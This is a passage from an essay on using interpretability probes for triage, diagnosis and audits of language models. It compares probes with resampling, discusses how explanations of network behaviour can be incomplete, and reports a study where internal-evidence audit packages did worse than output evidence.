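A probe used for triage should be compared with whatever else a reviewer could do in the same time. The scepticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is relevant here, because asking the model again or searching for the source may sometimes work better than a probe. Obeso and colleagues made part of this comparison, and their probes detected invented details much better than repeated sampling did. The reviewer should also check a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the probe misses.

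Diagnosis starts after someone has found a failure, so the researcher doesn't need to prove that no other failures exist. If a model keeps giving the wrong dose, a probe might help show whether it has learned the wrong value or is misreading the document. The explanation can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers explained how small networks learned a type of mathematical operation, a second group found the explanation incomplete, and a third found gaps in both accounts. An explanation that leads to a fix that works on new cases is more trustworthy than one that only sounds plausible.

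More internal evidence can also make an audit worse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared reports written from output evidence with reports written from internal evidence on the same 60 cases. Reviewers rated the reports with internal evidence as less well supported by their evidence in 53 cases and less useful in 41. Those reports also contained more misuse of evidence in all 60. The internal packages averaged about 20 items and the output packages about three, so the amount of material may explain some of the difference. An auditor deciding whether a model misread a dose would probably do better with one tested finding about that error than with 20 loosely related measurements.
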